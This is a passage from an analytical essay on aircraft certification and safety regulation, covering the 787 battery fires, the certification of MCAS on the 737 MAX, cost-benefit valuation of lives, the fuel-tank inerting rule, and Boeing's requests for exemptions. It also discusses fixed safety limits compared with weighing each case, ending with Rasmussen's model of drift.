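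This is a second-hand account, and Collins's summary does not give the managers' reasons. But the NTSB confirms that the modified design had a stainless steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, so events supported the engineer's remedy. After the third event, which tested this design, the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau found liquid residue near the outside vent but no damage next to the enclosure. A cell had again failed far sooner than Boeing had predicted, but the enclosure still worked because its protection did not depend on how often cells failed.

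Boeing and the FAA defended the original approval. Their joint review concluded in 2014 that the 787 was "soundly designed" and met its intended level of safety. At a U.S. House hearing in June 2013, one speaker said that neither incident had compromised the safety of the aircraft. Both aircraft survived and no passenger died, but the Boston battery burned at the gate with no passengers on board, so it is weak evidence of how the same fire would have ended over an ocean.

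### MCAS and the four-second assumption

From Downer's account, we would expect trouble with a new battery but not with the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To make it handle more like older 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

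The fullest account of how MCAS was approved is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews. It is one party's work, and some of its language is harsh, but it quotes Boeing's internal documents at length and includes answers from Boeing and the FAA.

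The first version of MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked the aircraft's handling near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors are exposed and easily damaged. The House staff cite CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

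The ban on single failures applies only if the result would be catastrophic, so the number of sensors depended on how Boeing classed the severity of an unwanted activation. That classification depended on how fast pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and cut off the stabiliser's electric motor within four seconds, a figure it took from FAA guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support that guidance, and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

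In Boeing's own simulator sessions in 2012, one test pilot, helped by a colleague, dealt with the fault in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and called the result catastrophic because the aircraft had gained too much speed to recover. An engineer asked colleagues whether to class the failure as hazardous or to "step up to catastrophic", in case some pilots were too slow to notice it. Boeing kept the hazardous classification, which did not require a second sensor.

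Two test pilots can't show what proportion of airline crews would be slow, but the proportion does not matter much because the rules ban catastrophic single failures. If an ordinary crew could plausibly take 10 seconds, a single faulty sensor could destroy the aircraft, and Boeing would have had to change the design.

Boeing recorded the 10-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he had not known about the slow reaction, the single sensor or the possibility of repeated activation.

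Other engineers asked the right questions but got wrong or incomplete answers. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A week later, participants in a meeting decided that MCAS didn't need to be redesigned to deal with false readings.

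Boeing gave three main answers, the first two of them to the committee:

- Its engineers and pilots had considered repeated activation and concluded that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques.
- It had told regulators on numerous occasions that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests.
- MCAS did not really depend on one part, Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots in November 2018, because the trained pilot was part of the system.

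The second answer is partly right, since the House staff accept that some communications mentioned the wider range. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a rarely activated modification to an existing system, so FAA engineers gave it little attention. The international review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the low-speed version.

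The claim that pilots were the backup is much weaker, because most of them had never heard of MCAS. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it activated only far outside normal flight, and the FAA approved the removal. The House staff found no evidence showing whether he knew about the redesign.

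Boeing's simulator tests also left out most of what a real crew would face. A bad angle-of-attack sensor caused false airspeed and altitude readings and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The NTSB found that Boeing had not studied how the combination would affect pilots. Like the battery test, which lacked a ground wire, the simulator tests left out the conditions that made the failure dangerous.

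On 29 October 2018, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing reviewed the certification of MCAS in December 2018 and found no violation of the rules. A draft FAA review in February 2019 also identified no "noncompliances", although it found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency. The House staff took this as proof that the regulatory system was flawed, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed. The international reviewers wrote more cautiously that compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety" in complex aircraft.

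It is also possible that the two reviews were wrong about compliance. The NTSB pointed out that the rules already required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive, and Boeing had not considered all of them. The FAA's account of the redesign (2020) said the design had to be changed so that it met "all FAA requirements" when one sensor gave a false signal, which suggests that the original design did not. If so, the existing rules were adequate on this point, and the people applying them made the mistake.

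### The risk estimate between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The order did not mention MCAS. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency. The agency also decided that Boeing must change the software.

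In December, FAA engineers estimated the danger of leaving MCAS as it was, even with the new procedure. Assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly, they projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over about 30 years, in a fleet that would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, that would be about one crash in 29 million hours, a rate roughly 35 times the usual limit for a catastrophic condition.

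The House staff presented this as gambling with passengers' lives. But nobody planned to leave the software alone for 30 years. The FAA expected a correction by July 2019, so its decision concerned a much shorter period. A rough calculation shows how the decision could have looked reasonable:

1. 4,800 aircraft × 30 years = 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes is one per 9,600 aircraft-years.
2. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months is 233 aircraft-years.
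3. The expected number of crashes before the correction is 233 ÷ 9,600 = 0.024, or about a 1-in-40 chance of one.

A 1-in-40 chance of losing an airliner is high by the standards of aircraft certification, but officials had to weigh it against the consequences of grounding the fleet, and they hoped the new procedure would protect the fleet. The estimate depended almost entirely on how often pilots would fail. The expected number of crashes would rise to 0.24 if one crew in 10 failed, and to 1.2 if one in two did.

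The evidence then available did not support the figure of one in 100. Two airline crews had experienced the fault, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. The first recovered on 28 October with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the second crashed the next day. Pilots had since received a warning, which should have improved their chances, but nobody had tested by how much. The FAA also did not have Boeing's simulator result, in which one of two test pilots had reacted too slowly.

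Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision, saying that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them to do certain things. He told the committee's staff he had not known the details of the risk analysis. At a hearing in December 2019, Dickson said the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made the estimate. He later wrote that after the crash the agency did know that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. Both statements can be true because investigators had not finished their work, but the FAA knew enough to identify MCAS as the part that needed changing.

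Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, the FAA grounded the fleet when satellite data and wreckage suggested a common cause.

### Bad trade-offs, false premises and withheld facts

Choosing a lighter battery was a defensible trade-off. The 787 still uses lithium-ion batteries, now inside steel boxes that add back some of the weight saved. The original decision to leave out the box may have followed from a false premise rather than a bad trade-off. Anyone who believed that a battery fire would happen less than once in a billion hours had good reason to think a heavy box was unnecessary. Valuing safety more highly would have changed little for such a person, who needed a better test or more doubt about the existing one.

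The aircraft already carried two sensors, so using only one for MCAS was not a trade-off between safety and weight. Boeing's KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force had a version of MCAS that used two. Boeing chose one mainly because it assumed that pilots would react in four seconds. At first it shared this mistake with the FAA, whose guidance it was using. After the 2012 simulator sessions, Boeing had a reason to doubt the assumption, but the FAA did not.

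Money had a clearer influence on training. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX cheaply, and leaving MCAS out of the manual helped keep the differences small. This lowered training costs but left pilots knowing less about the aircraft. Boeing made the same trade-off when it kept an older crew-alerting system and did without synthetic airspeed, a calculated check on the sensors. The FAA agreed to the omission from the manual, but its consent is poor evidence that the trade-off was sound if its officials did not understand how powerful MCAS had become.

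The 10-second result is the clearest case of information not reaching the people who needed it. The FAA apparently did not have the result, even though at least four of the engineers who prepared, reviewed or received the documents were designees, who act for the agency. The House staff's evidence does not show that anyone at Boeing deliberately hid it.

The FAA's decision to keep the MAX in service after the Lion Air crash was a trade-off that relied on a doubtful premise. Officials could have honestly made the same decision with a crew failure rate of 1 in 100, but it would have been very hard to defend with a rate of 1 in 10.

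When the FAA approved the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, it no longer accepted a quick pilot reaction as protection against this failure. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors, activates only once each time they show a high angle, and leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. The FAA also required that a safe landing after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

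## Paying for safety and granting exceptions

The engineers choosing between three wing panels could work out what extra weight costs in fuel, but not what extra damage tolerance is worth. American regulators also have to put a value on safety whenever they propose a safety rule, and they have an official figure for doing so. They must also decide how to respond when a manufacturer argues that it needs more time to comply with a rule or that complying would cost too much.

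### What a regulator will pay to prevent a death

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government assigns to preventing one expected death when it compares a rule's costs and benefits. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated online) puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

Economists infer the figure from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives choices of jobs and consumer products as examples. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

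The engineers could use that figure to finish their calculation. Suppose a crack-resistant panel adds 100 kg to each of 1,000 aircraft. At the fuel price used earlier, carrying the panels costs $240,000 per aircraft, or $240 million for the fleet. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the panels must prevent about 17 deaths to justify that expense. If a typical crash would kill 150 people, that means preventing at least 0.11 expected crashes over the fleet's working life. Estimating whether the panels would do so is usually harder than calculating this threshold.

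The official value started at $2.5 million in 1993, according to the Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). The department raised it to $5.8 million in 2008 and to $9.6 million for 2015. Consumer prices little more than doubled between 1993 and 2025, so most of the increase reflects higher incomes and newer research. A safety measure that failed the test in 1993 could therefore pass today, even if the danger and the real cost had not changed.

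One objection is that richer people can pay more for safety, so a value of life based on what people will pay favours them. The department avoids the worst of this by using one figure for everybody, whether they fly first class or ride a bus. Another objection, that nobody should price lives at all, is part of the case for fixed limits. Disputes over aviation rules have usually been about how many deaths a rule would prevent rather than the price put on each life, as with the rule on fuel tank explosions.

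### The fuel-tank rule

On 17 July 1996, TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the nearly empty centre wing tank had ignited. Air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank had warmed it while the aircraft waited on the ground. The investigators thought a short circuit had most likely ignited the vapour by sending too much voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge's wiring, but they could not be certain.

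Engineers can prevent such an explosion by removing whatever could ignite the vapour or by making the vapour impossible to ignite. The FAA began with the first approach. Its *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) required manufacturers to show that their tank designs ruled out ignition sources.

The second method is usually inerting, which means filling the empty part of the tank with nitrogen so that too little oxygen remains for a fire. Some military aircraft already did this. Two groups advising the FAA, with members from the airlines and manufacturers, studied inerting for airliners and reported in 1998 and 2001. Both concluded that it would cost far more than the accidents it would prevent.

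FAA engineers then built a simpler system. It pushed compressed air from the engines through bundles of hollow fibres, which separated out much of the oxygen, and fed the rest into the tank. Three decisions kept it cheap:

- The engineers found that reducing oxygen to about 12 per cent at sea level was enough, whereas the 2001 group had aimed for 10.
- They used the pressure of the engine air directly and did without a heavy compressor.
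- They did not fit a backup, so a tank would sometimes be flammable.

The last decision would be unacceptable for a flight control. It made sense here because an explosion still needed an ignition source, and the 2001 rule was meant to remove those. The system was a second layer of protection and could prevent most explosions without working on every flight.

Critics of cost-benefit tests often complain that they compare a benefit with the cost of today's equipment, before anybody has had a reason to make it cheaper. The advisory groups' findings, for example, may well have been right about the systems they priced, but it would have been wrong to conclude that inerting itself was not worth having. Pressure from accident investigators, outside the cost-benefit calculation, also helped. AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety* reported that they had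 kept the measure on their list of most wanted improvements since 2002.

The FAA published its final rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes*, on 21 July 2008, twelve years after the accident. In general, manufacturers had to ensure that the affected tanks contained flammable vapour no more than about 3 per cent of the time, averaged across the fleet, but the rule did not prescribe an inerting technology. Airlines had roughly nine years to modify passenger aircraft already in service. They did not have to modify existing cargo aircraft, which carry so few people that the same equipment would save far fewer lives for the money.

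In its *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley* (2008), the Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, told the White House official who reviewed new regulations that it shared the FAA's goal but "cannot support this proposal as written". The FAA estimated that the equipment would cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000 per aircraft, for about 2,700 aircraft already flying. The total is between $270 million and $810 million, excluding the cost of fitting new aircraft and the fuel needed to carry and run the equipment.

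The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the FAA had compared eight alternatives and found that the rule had benefits that "justify its costs". The wording allows for benefits that are smaller in dollars than the costs, if an agency can give other good reasons. A simplified calculation shows why the FAA might have wanted that room. Suppose that:

1. Without any new measures, the aircraft covered would suffer four explosions over 30 years, spread evenly, with an average of 100 deaths each.
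2. Each death prevented is worth $5.8 million, the department's figure in 2008.
3. Inerting costs $600 million in present-day terms and prevents every explosion that the ignition rule does not.

Economists discount later benefits, which means giving them less weight than immediate ones. US agencies have usually applied rates of 3 and 7 per cent a year.

| Explosions the ignition rule prevents | Deaths left for inerting to prevent | Value at 3 per cent | Value at 7 per cent |
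|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 300 | $1,140 million | $720 million |
| 50 per cent | 200 | $760 million | $480 million |
| 75 per cent | 100 | $380 million | $240 million |

Inerting is worth $600 million at either discount rate if the ignition rule prevents a quarter of explosions, and at neither if it prevents three-quarters. Between those figures, whether it is worth that much depends on the discount rate. The FAA's central assumption was that the rule would prevent about half of future explosions, and the industry expected it to prevent more.

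Nobody could measure that share, but the accident record gave the FAA some support. Centre tanks had also exploded on a Philippine Airlines 737 in 1990 and a Thai Airways 737 in 2001, and investigators did not establish the ignition source with certainty in any of the three cases. Engineers can hardly be confident of having removed a source that nobody has identified, whereas inerting also protects against unknown sources. But the same record counts against the FAA on the number of deaths to expect from an explosion. The Philippine and Thai aircraft were on the ground, and the explosions killed eight people and one person respectively, so the three accidents average about 80 deaths, not 230.

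Discounting future lives strikes many people as wrong, because a death in 2035 is no less bad than one in 2008. Defenders reply that money not spent now can grow and save more people later. That works only if someone spends the money on saving people, and an airline that avoids a $200,000 modification has no obligation to do so. Discounting is easier to defend as a way of comparing rules than as a reason to reject a rule that narrowly fails a cost-benefit test.

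The number of rare events can also differ widely from the average. The GAO noted the FAA's view that evaluating the distribution of events such as fuel-tank explosions is important when modelling them. In the example's middle row, two explosions remain, on average, for inerting to prevent. If explosions occur independently, there is about a 14 per cent chance of none, in which case the airlines would have bought equipment that prevented nothing, and about the same chance of four or more. Either the airlines' objection or the FAA's rule could therefore look foolish afterwards, even if it had been reasonable.

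Later experience has not settled the argument. US airlines had no other accident like TWA 800 in the following two decades, but for most of that time many of their aircraft did not yet have inerting. Nobody can tell from the record how many explosions the equipment has prevented.

### Infants on laps

In a dispute over child seats on aircraft, the FAA argued that requiring them would kill more people than it saved, so the argument did not depend on putting a price on life. US rules allow a child under two to fly on an adult's lap without a ticket, but no adult can reliably hold a child in a crash. Four infants were on laps when United flight 232 broke up at Sioux City in 1989, and one of them died. In 1994 a USAir jet crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, and a nine-month-old girl died after her mother, who survived, could not keep hold of her. The next year, the NTSB asked the FAA to require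 a restraint for everyone on board.

If small children had to use restraints on aircraft, parents would normally have to buy them a seat. The FAA argued that some families would drive instead, which is much more dangerous per mile than flying. In a 1995 report to Congress, the agency estimated that over ten years the requirement would prevent about five deaths in aircraft and cause about 80 on the roads. It used the same reasoning in 2005 when it decided against a requirement. It still recommends that parents buy a seat and use a restraint.

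In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) independently estimated that restraints would prevent about 0.4 infant deaths a year in US air crashes. Additional road deaths would outnumber the lives saved if more than about 5 to 10 per cent of the families switched to driving. They thought the share was unlikely to exceed 15 per cent, at which there would be 1.5 to 3 road deaths for every infant saved. The FAA's figures imply a much higher ratio of 16 to 1, but on either estimate the requirement could do net harm.

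The NTSB was not persuaded that families would switch to driving in significant numbers. In 2004 it looked at past changes in air travel and found no clear matching change in road deaths. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the increase the FAA predicted would be too small to detect in the national figures. Eighty deaths over ten years is eight a year, or about 0.02 per cent of the more than 40,000 people then dying on American roads each year. For the same reason, nobody could check the FAA's prediction.

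The critics' better argument is that the number of families who would drive instead of fly depends on the price of the extra seat, which the FAA took as fixed. Airlines could sell infant seats cheaply, or regulators could require them to. If hardly any families then switched to driving, the argument from road deaths would no longer hold.

The requirement would still be very expensive for each life saved. Newman and his colleagues found that, even if nobody drove instead, every extra dollar per family's round trip added about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At $100 a trip, that is $640 million, or 45 times the current official value of a statistical life. The fare overstates the real cost when the seat would otherwise have flown empty, because most of the money is then a transfer from the family to the airline. But the real cost per trip would have to be no more than a little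 over two dollars for the cost per life saved to match the official value. The FAA therefore had a strong economic argument against the requirement, but it emphasised that more infants would travel by car, which is a much easier argument to make about infants than cost.

### When a new version may skip a newer rule

A cost-benefit test for a new rule covers every aircraft it affects. Manufacturers can also ask to leave one aircraft out. For derivatives of an existing design, the main route is the changed product rule, which the FAA adopted in 2000. A manufacturer that changes an approved design must normally meet the requirements in force when it applies for the change. It may meet older ones if:

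- the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the part of the aircraft concerned; or
- meeting the newer requirement would not materially improve safety, or would be "impractical".

"Impractical" here means something close to "not worth it". FAA guidance lets a manufacturer show that the cost of complying is out of proportion to the safety gained. This is reasonable because if every derivative had to meet every new rule, manufacturers might keep selling the old version, and airlines would get none of the improvements. But the manufacturer supplies most of the numbers, and it agrees the exception with the FAA while they set the certification basis. The public has no chance to comment on these exceptions, although it does when a manufacturer petitions for an exemption.

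Boeing obtained an exception for the 737 MAX's cockpit alerts. Under a requirement the FAA had updated in 2010, alerts must help pilots see which problem is most urgent, and pilots must be able to silence a false alert that interferes with flying. Boeing's other airliners had a central display that lists faults in order of urgency, but the 737 still relied on an older arrangement of lights and separate warnings. In 2014 Boeing argued that full compliance would be impractical because of the cost, and the FAA agreed to an exception for parts of the requirement.

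The decision looks worse after the two MAX crashes, in which the crews also faced false stall warnings. At the department's 2014 value of $9.4 million per life, the 346 deaths come to about $3.3 billion. That whole sum shouldn't be set against the cost of a new alerting system, because nobody can show that better alerts would have saved either aircraft. The crews' first problem was a bad sensor, and a central display would have received the same bad data. The case for the exception was weak because the cost of a new system was fairly easy to estimate and the benefit was not. Under those conditions, a test of whether the cost is out of proportion to the benefit tends to favour whoever is arguing from the cost.

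### Congress's bargain on cockpit alerts

In 2020 Congress took away some of that discretion by barring the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. This gave Boeing two years to finish the two remaining MAX models, the MAX 7 (the smallest) and the MAX 10 (the largest), but it missed the deadline. *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules*, a Seattle Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, reports that Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, had threatened to cancel the MAX 10 unless Congress changed the law.

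Congress gave way in the last days of December 2022, but it attached conditions. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* explains the main ones. Every MAX must get two improvements developed for the MAX 10. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack reading, calculated from other data, to check the two physical sensors. The other is a means of shutting off false stall and overspeed warnings. The timetable runs from the MAX 10's certification:

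- After one year, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX without the improvements.
- After three years, nobody may operate one without them.

Boeing has to pay for the work. The U.S. Code also records a duty on the FAA to brief Congress on progress every quarter.

Boeing's supporters argued that pilots who switch between MAX models are safer with one kind of cockpit than with two. That argument has some merit, but it would also have justified leaving the old alerts on every model indefinitely. The conditions were better because they made the whole fleet alike at a higher standard. Most passengers who fly on a MAX will be on a MAX 8 or 9, which the 2020 deadline would never have affected. Congress gave up a complete modern system on two models and got two specific improvements on all of them, aimed at faults that had occurred in the crashes. That may well have been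 better for the travelling public as a whole.

The timetable was the weak part of the agreement because its deadlines depended on the MAX 10's certification, so every delay to that aircraft also delayed the improvements to aircraft already carrying passengers. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that new aircraft will need the improvements from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

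### An anti-ice system that pilots had to remember to switch off

The MAX 7 had another problem, which Boeing discovered in 2023. Its engine anti-ice system, which heats the air inlet at the front of the engine's casing, could overheat the inlet if it stayed on in dry air. Damage could begin after five minutes. The MAX's inlets are carbon composite, unlike the metal ones on older 737s. In August the FAA warned that an inlet could break up, and that the pieces could pierce the cabin or damage the wing or tail badly enough to cause a loss of control. It ordered pilots of the MAX 8 and 9 to switch the system off once they had left icy conditions, but nothing in the cockpit reminded them to do so.

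Boeing asked to certify the MAX 7 with the same defect and the same procedure while it designed a remedy. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023) lists the requirements from which Boeing sought exemption, including parts of section 25.1309. The exemption would have lasted until 31 May 2026.

In its petition, Boeing called a break-up "extremely improbable". It said the failure needed several independent faults in particular conditions, and that the MAX had flown more than 6.5 million hours without losing any parts this way. That record is some evidence of safety, especially since pilots flew most of those hours before anyone told them to limit the system's use. But by the method used earlier for direct tests, 6.5 million hours without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure happens less than once in about 2.2 million hours. The usual limit for a catastrophic condition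 is more than 400 times stricter.

Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, two retired FAA safety engineers, disputed the claim about independent faults. Both advise the Foundation for Aviation Safety, which a former Boeing manager set up. "A pilot forgetting to turn it off, that's all it takes," Jacobsen told the newspaper. Dostert added that the overheating could damage both engines at once, so it was also a possible common-cause failure. The dispute was partly about whether a forgotten switch counts as a failure, because if it does, one failure might be enough, whereas several equipment failures may be needed otherwise. Boeing had also relied on pilots to deal with MCAS, but remembering the switch was arguably harder because no warning prompted them to do it.

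Boeing's best argument was that the MAX 7 would be no less safe than the MAX 8s and 9s already flying. John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, thought the comparison failed because finding an unsafe condition in an aircraft already in service is different from certifying a new aircraft with a known unsafe condition. He did not want to ground the existing fleet, and called the procedure "probably the best compromise" available for it.

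Although the inlet is equally dangerous on either aircraft, Cox's distinction makes sense because grounding hundreds of airliners would have cancelled flights immediately, while withholding approval from the MAX 7 mainly delayed sales. Refusal also gave Boeing a stronger reason to finish the redesign. However, an airline that could not get a MAX 7 might fly a MAX 8 on the same route, exposing its passengers to the same risk the refusal was meant to spare them.

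On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Later that month, after pressure from Senator Tammy Duckworth, Boeing withdrew the petition before the FAA had ruled on it. According to CBS News' *Boeing withdraws request for safety waiver for the 737 Max 7*, the company said it was still confident in the safety of its proposal but would instead "incorporate an engineering solution" before certification.

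On 3 August 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 7 with a redesigned anti-ice system. According to the agency's statement on the approval (FAA, 2026), the changes prevent the inlet from overheating. The approval came about two months after the exemption would have expired, so the withdrawal does not appear to have produced a remedy much sooner than Boeing had planned. It did prevent any MAX 7 from carrying passengers with the defect in the meantime. The delay was expensive, although other work on the aircraft also took time. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, cited an estimate that Boeing had already built about 30 of them. Southwest Airlines, the first customer, expected to start flying the model within months but had not included it in its published schedule, which ran to March 2027.

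### A computer with a long record and incomplete paperwork

In January 2025, a year after withdrawing the anti-ice petition, Boeing asked for another temporary exemption, this time for the MAX 7 and the MAX 10. It concerned the stall-management yaw damper, a computer that warns pilots of an approaching stall and helps stop the nose from swinging side to side.

Boeing had developed earlier versions of the computer's software to Level B, the industry standard for software whose failure could be hazardous. During work on the MAX 7, Boeing and the FAA concluded that the software should meet Level A, the standard for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Level A requires more thorough checking of how engineers wrote and tested the program. Flight International reported that Boeing wanted until the end of October 2028 to show that the existing computer already met Level A without changes.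 Boeing was asking for more time to produce evidence that the computer had no fault, whereas everyone agreed that the anti-ice system's design had one.

The service record was also much longer. Boeing said that 737s had flown more than 270 million hours in over 25 years with no significant yaw-damper problems caused by the computer. If so, we can be 95 per cent confident that such a problem occurs less than once in 90 million hours. That limit is still about eleven times higher than one in a billion. Most of the record also comes from earlier software, and a small change can make a program fail, however well the previous version worked. Boeing said its testing had shown that the adjustments did not affect safety, but the extra Level A work is meant to check that sort of claim.

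The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, asked the FAA in February 2025 to refuse the exemption. It wanted Boeing to finish certifying the computer before the aircraft entered service, and objected in particular to the exemption's length. The Foundation for Aviation Safety also opposed the request. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing blamed "increased regulatory expectations" for the problem. This is partly fair, since the same computer was flying legally on the MAX 8 and 9. But the expectations rose for a good reason. A new analysis had found that a failure could be worse than engineers had thought.

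Boeing also had a safety argument. The synthetic angle-of-attack reading, which Congress had made a condition of its 2022 decision, runs partly on this computer. Boeing said it could not switch the feature on until the computer complied or the FAA granted an exemption. Refusing the exemption would therefore have kept a known improvement off the aircraft to guard against a fault that nobody had seen. AirInsight (2025), an aviation consultancy, estimated that a refusal could delay the two models by another 12 to 18 months. The three-year countdown for the rest of the fleet would also have started later.

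This was a stronger case for an exemption than the anti-ice petition, since the computer had no known defect, did not depend on a pilot's memory and offered a safety gain in return for the extra time. The union's complaint about the length was still reasonable, because a shorter exemption, with a date for each stage of the missing work, would have kept most of the benefit and made it harder for Boeing to delay the work. An earlier exemption gives some reason to think such deadlines can work. In September 2023 the FAA excused the MAX 7's version of the same computer from rules on lightning and radiation, on condition that Boeing updated it by March 2027. Jalopnik's *Boeing Pulls Request For Safety Exemption, Decides To Make Planes Safer Instead* reported in 2025 that Boeing had told the FAA it no longer needed that exemption.

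The January 2025 request was still under review at that point. The FAA has since certified both aircraft, but this doesn't show whether it granted the request. The FAA stated that the MAX 7 meets all applicable requirements, which could be true with or without an exemption, because an exempted requirement no longer applies. If the FAA granted the request on Boeing's terms, Boeing must finish the Level A work by the end of October 2028, a year before every MAX in service needs the angle-of-attack system that depends on it.

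## When a fixed limit is better than weighing each case

Most limits that aircraft engineers treat as binding began as compromises. The US Army Air Corps chose a safety factor of 1.5 because it matched the way pilots already flew, and British regulators arrived at the limit of one in a billion by assuming that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A manufacturer that asks for an exemption wants the regulator to weigh the trade-offs again for one aircraft. The regulator needs a reason to refuse, because it set the limit by weighing those trade-offs in the first place.

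Any fixed limit will give the wrong answer in some cases. A wing that breaks at 1.49 times a load that engineers know precisely may be safer than one that breaks at 1.51 times a load they have guessed. Someone who could judge every case perfectly would do better without limits, so the argument for limits depends on how well people judge in practice.

### Estimates that nobody can correct

Suppose manufacturers ask a regulator 100 times for permission to leave out a backup part, and each omission saves $1 million. In 95 cases the part really is unnecessary. In the other five, leaving it out leads to deaths and damage with an expected cost of $100 million. A regulator with a fixed rule refuses every request, so nobody saves or loses anything. A regulator that weighs each case approves the 95 harmless omissions, plus any dangerous ones that it fails to recognise. If m is the share of dangerous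 omissions it misses, the net saving in millions of dollars is:

95 − (5 × 99 × m) = 95 − 495m

| Dangerous omissions the regulator misses | Result of weighing each case |
|---|---|
| None | $95 million gained |
| 10 per cent | $45.5 million gained |
| 20 per cent | $4 million lost |
| 30 per cent | $53.5 million lost |

Weighing each case is better than the fixed rule only if the regulator misses fewer than about 19 per cent of the dangerous omissions. Engineers can learn how often they misjudge common failures, because their mistakes soon show up in service, but a failure expected once in 100 million hours may not occur until the people who estimated its rate have retired.

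The result also depends on the price of the backup. If each backup cost $20 million, a regulator that approved all 100 requests without reading them would save $2 billion and cause $500 million of harm. Requiring the backup would then be a bad rule, even if the regulator had poor judgement. Uncertainty about rare disasters therefore supports fixed limits mainly where the protection costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

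The people who make the estimates often work for the company that will gain from a favourable answer. Even an honest engineer may check a welcome result less carefully than an unwelcome one. If that raised the share of missed dangers from 10 to 25 per cent, the gain of $45.5 million in the example would become a loss of about $29 million.

A fixed limit reduces the influence of self-interest but does not remove it, because somebody still has to decide when the limit applies. For example, Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as hazardous rather than catastrophic, so the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply to it. Regulators also have an interest in being cautious, because an official can expect a public inquiry after approving a design that later crashes, but not after delaying a safe aircraft by two years. Self-interest is therefore a reason to distrust both manufacturers'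 and regulators' estimates, but it does not show that the strictest limit is right.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

A series of concessions can be harmful even if each one is harmless on its own. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known explanation of how this happens in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. The business fails if they cross the first, the staff have more work than they can bear if they cross the second, and the work is no longer safe if they cross the third.

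Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from business failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also push the work towards the safety boundary. Nobody has to plan this, because people vary how they do a job from day to day and keep the variations that save time or money. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

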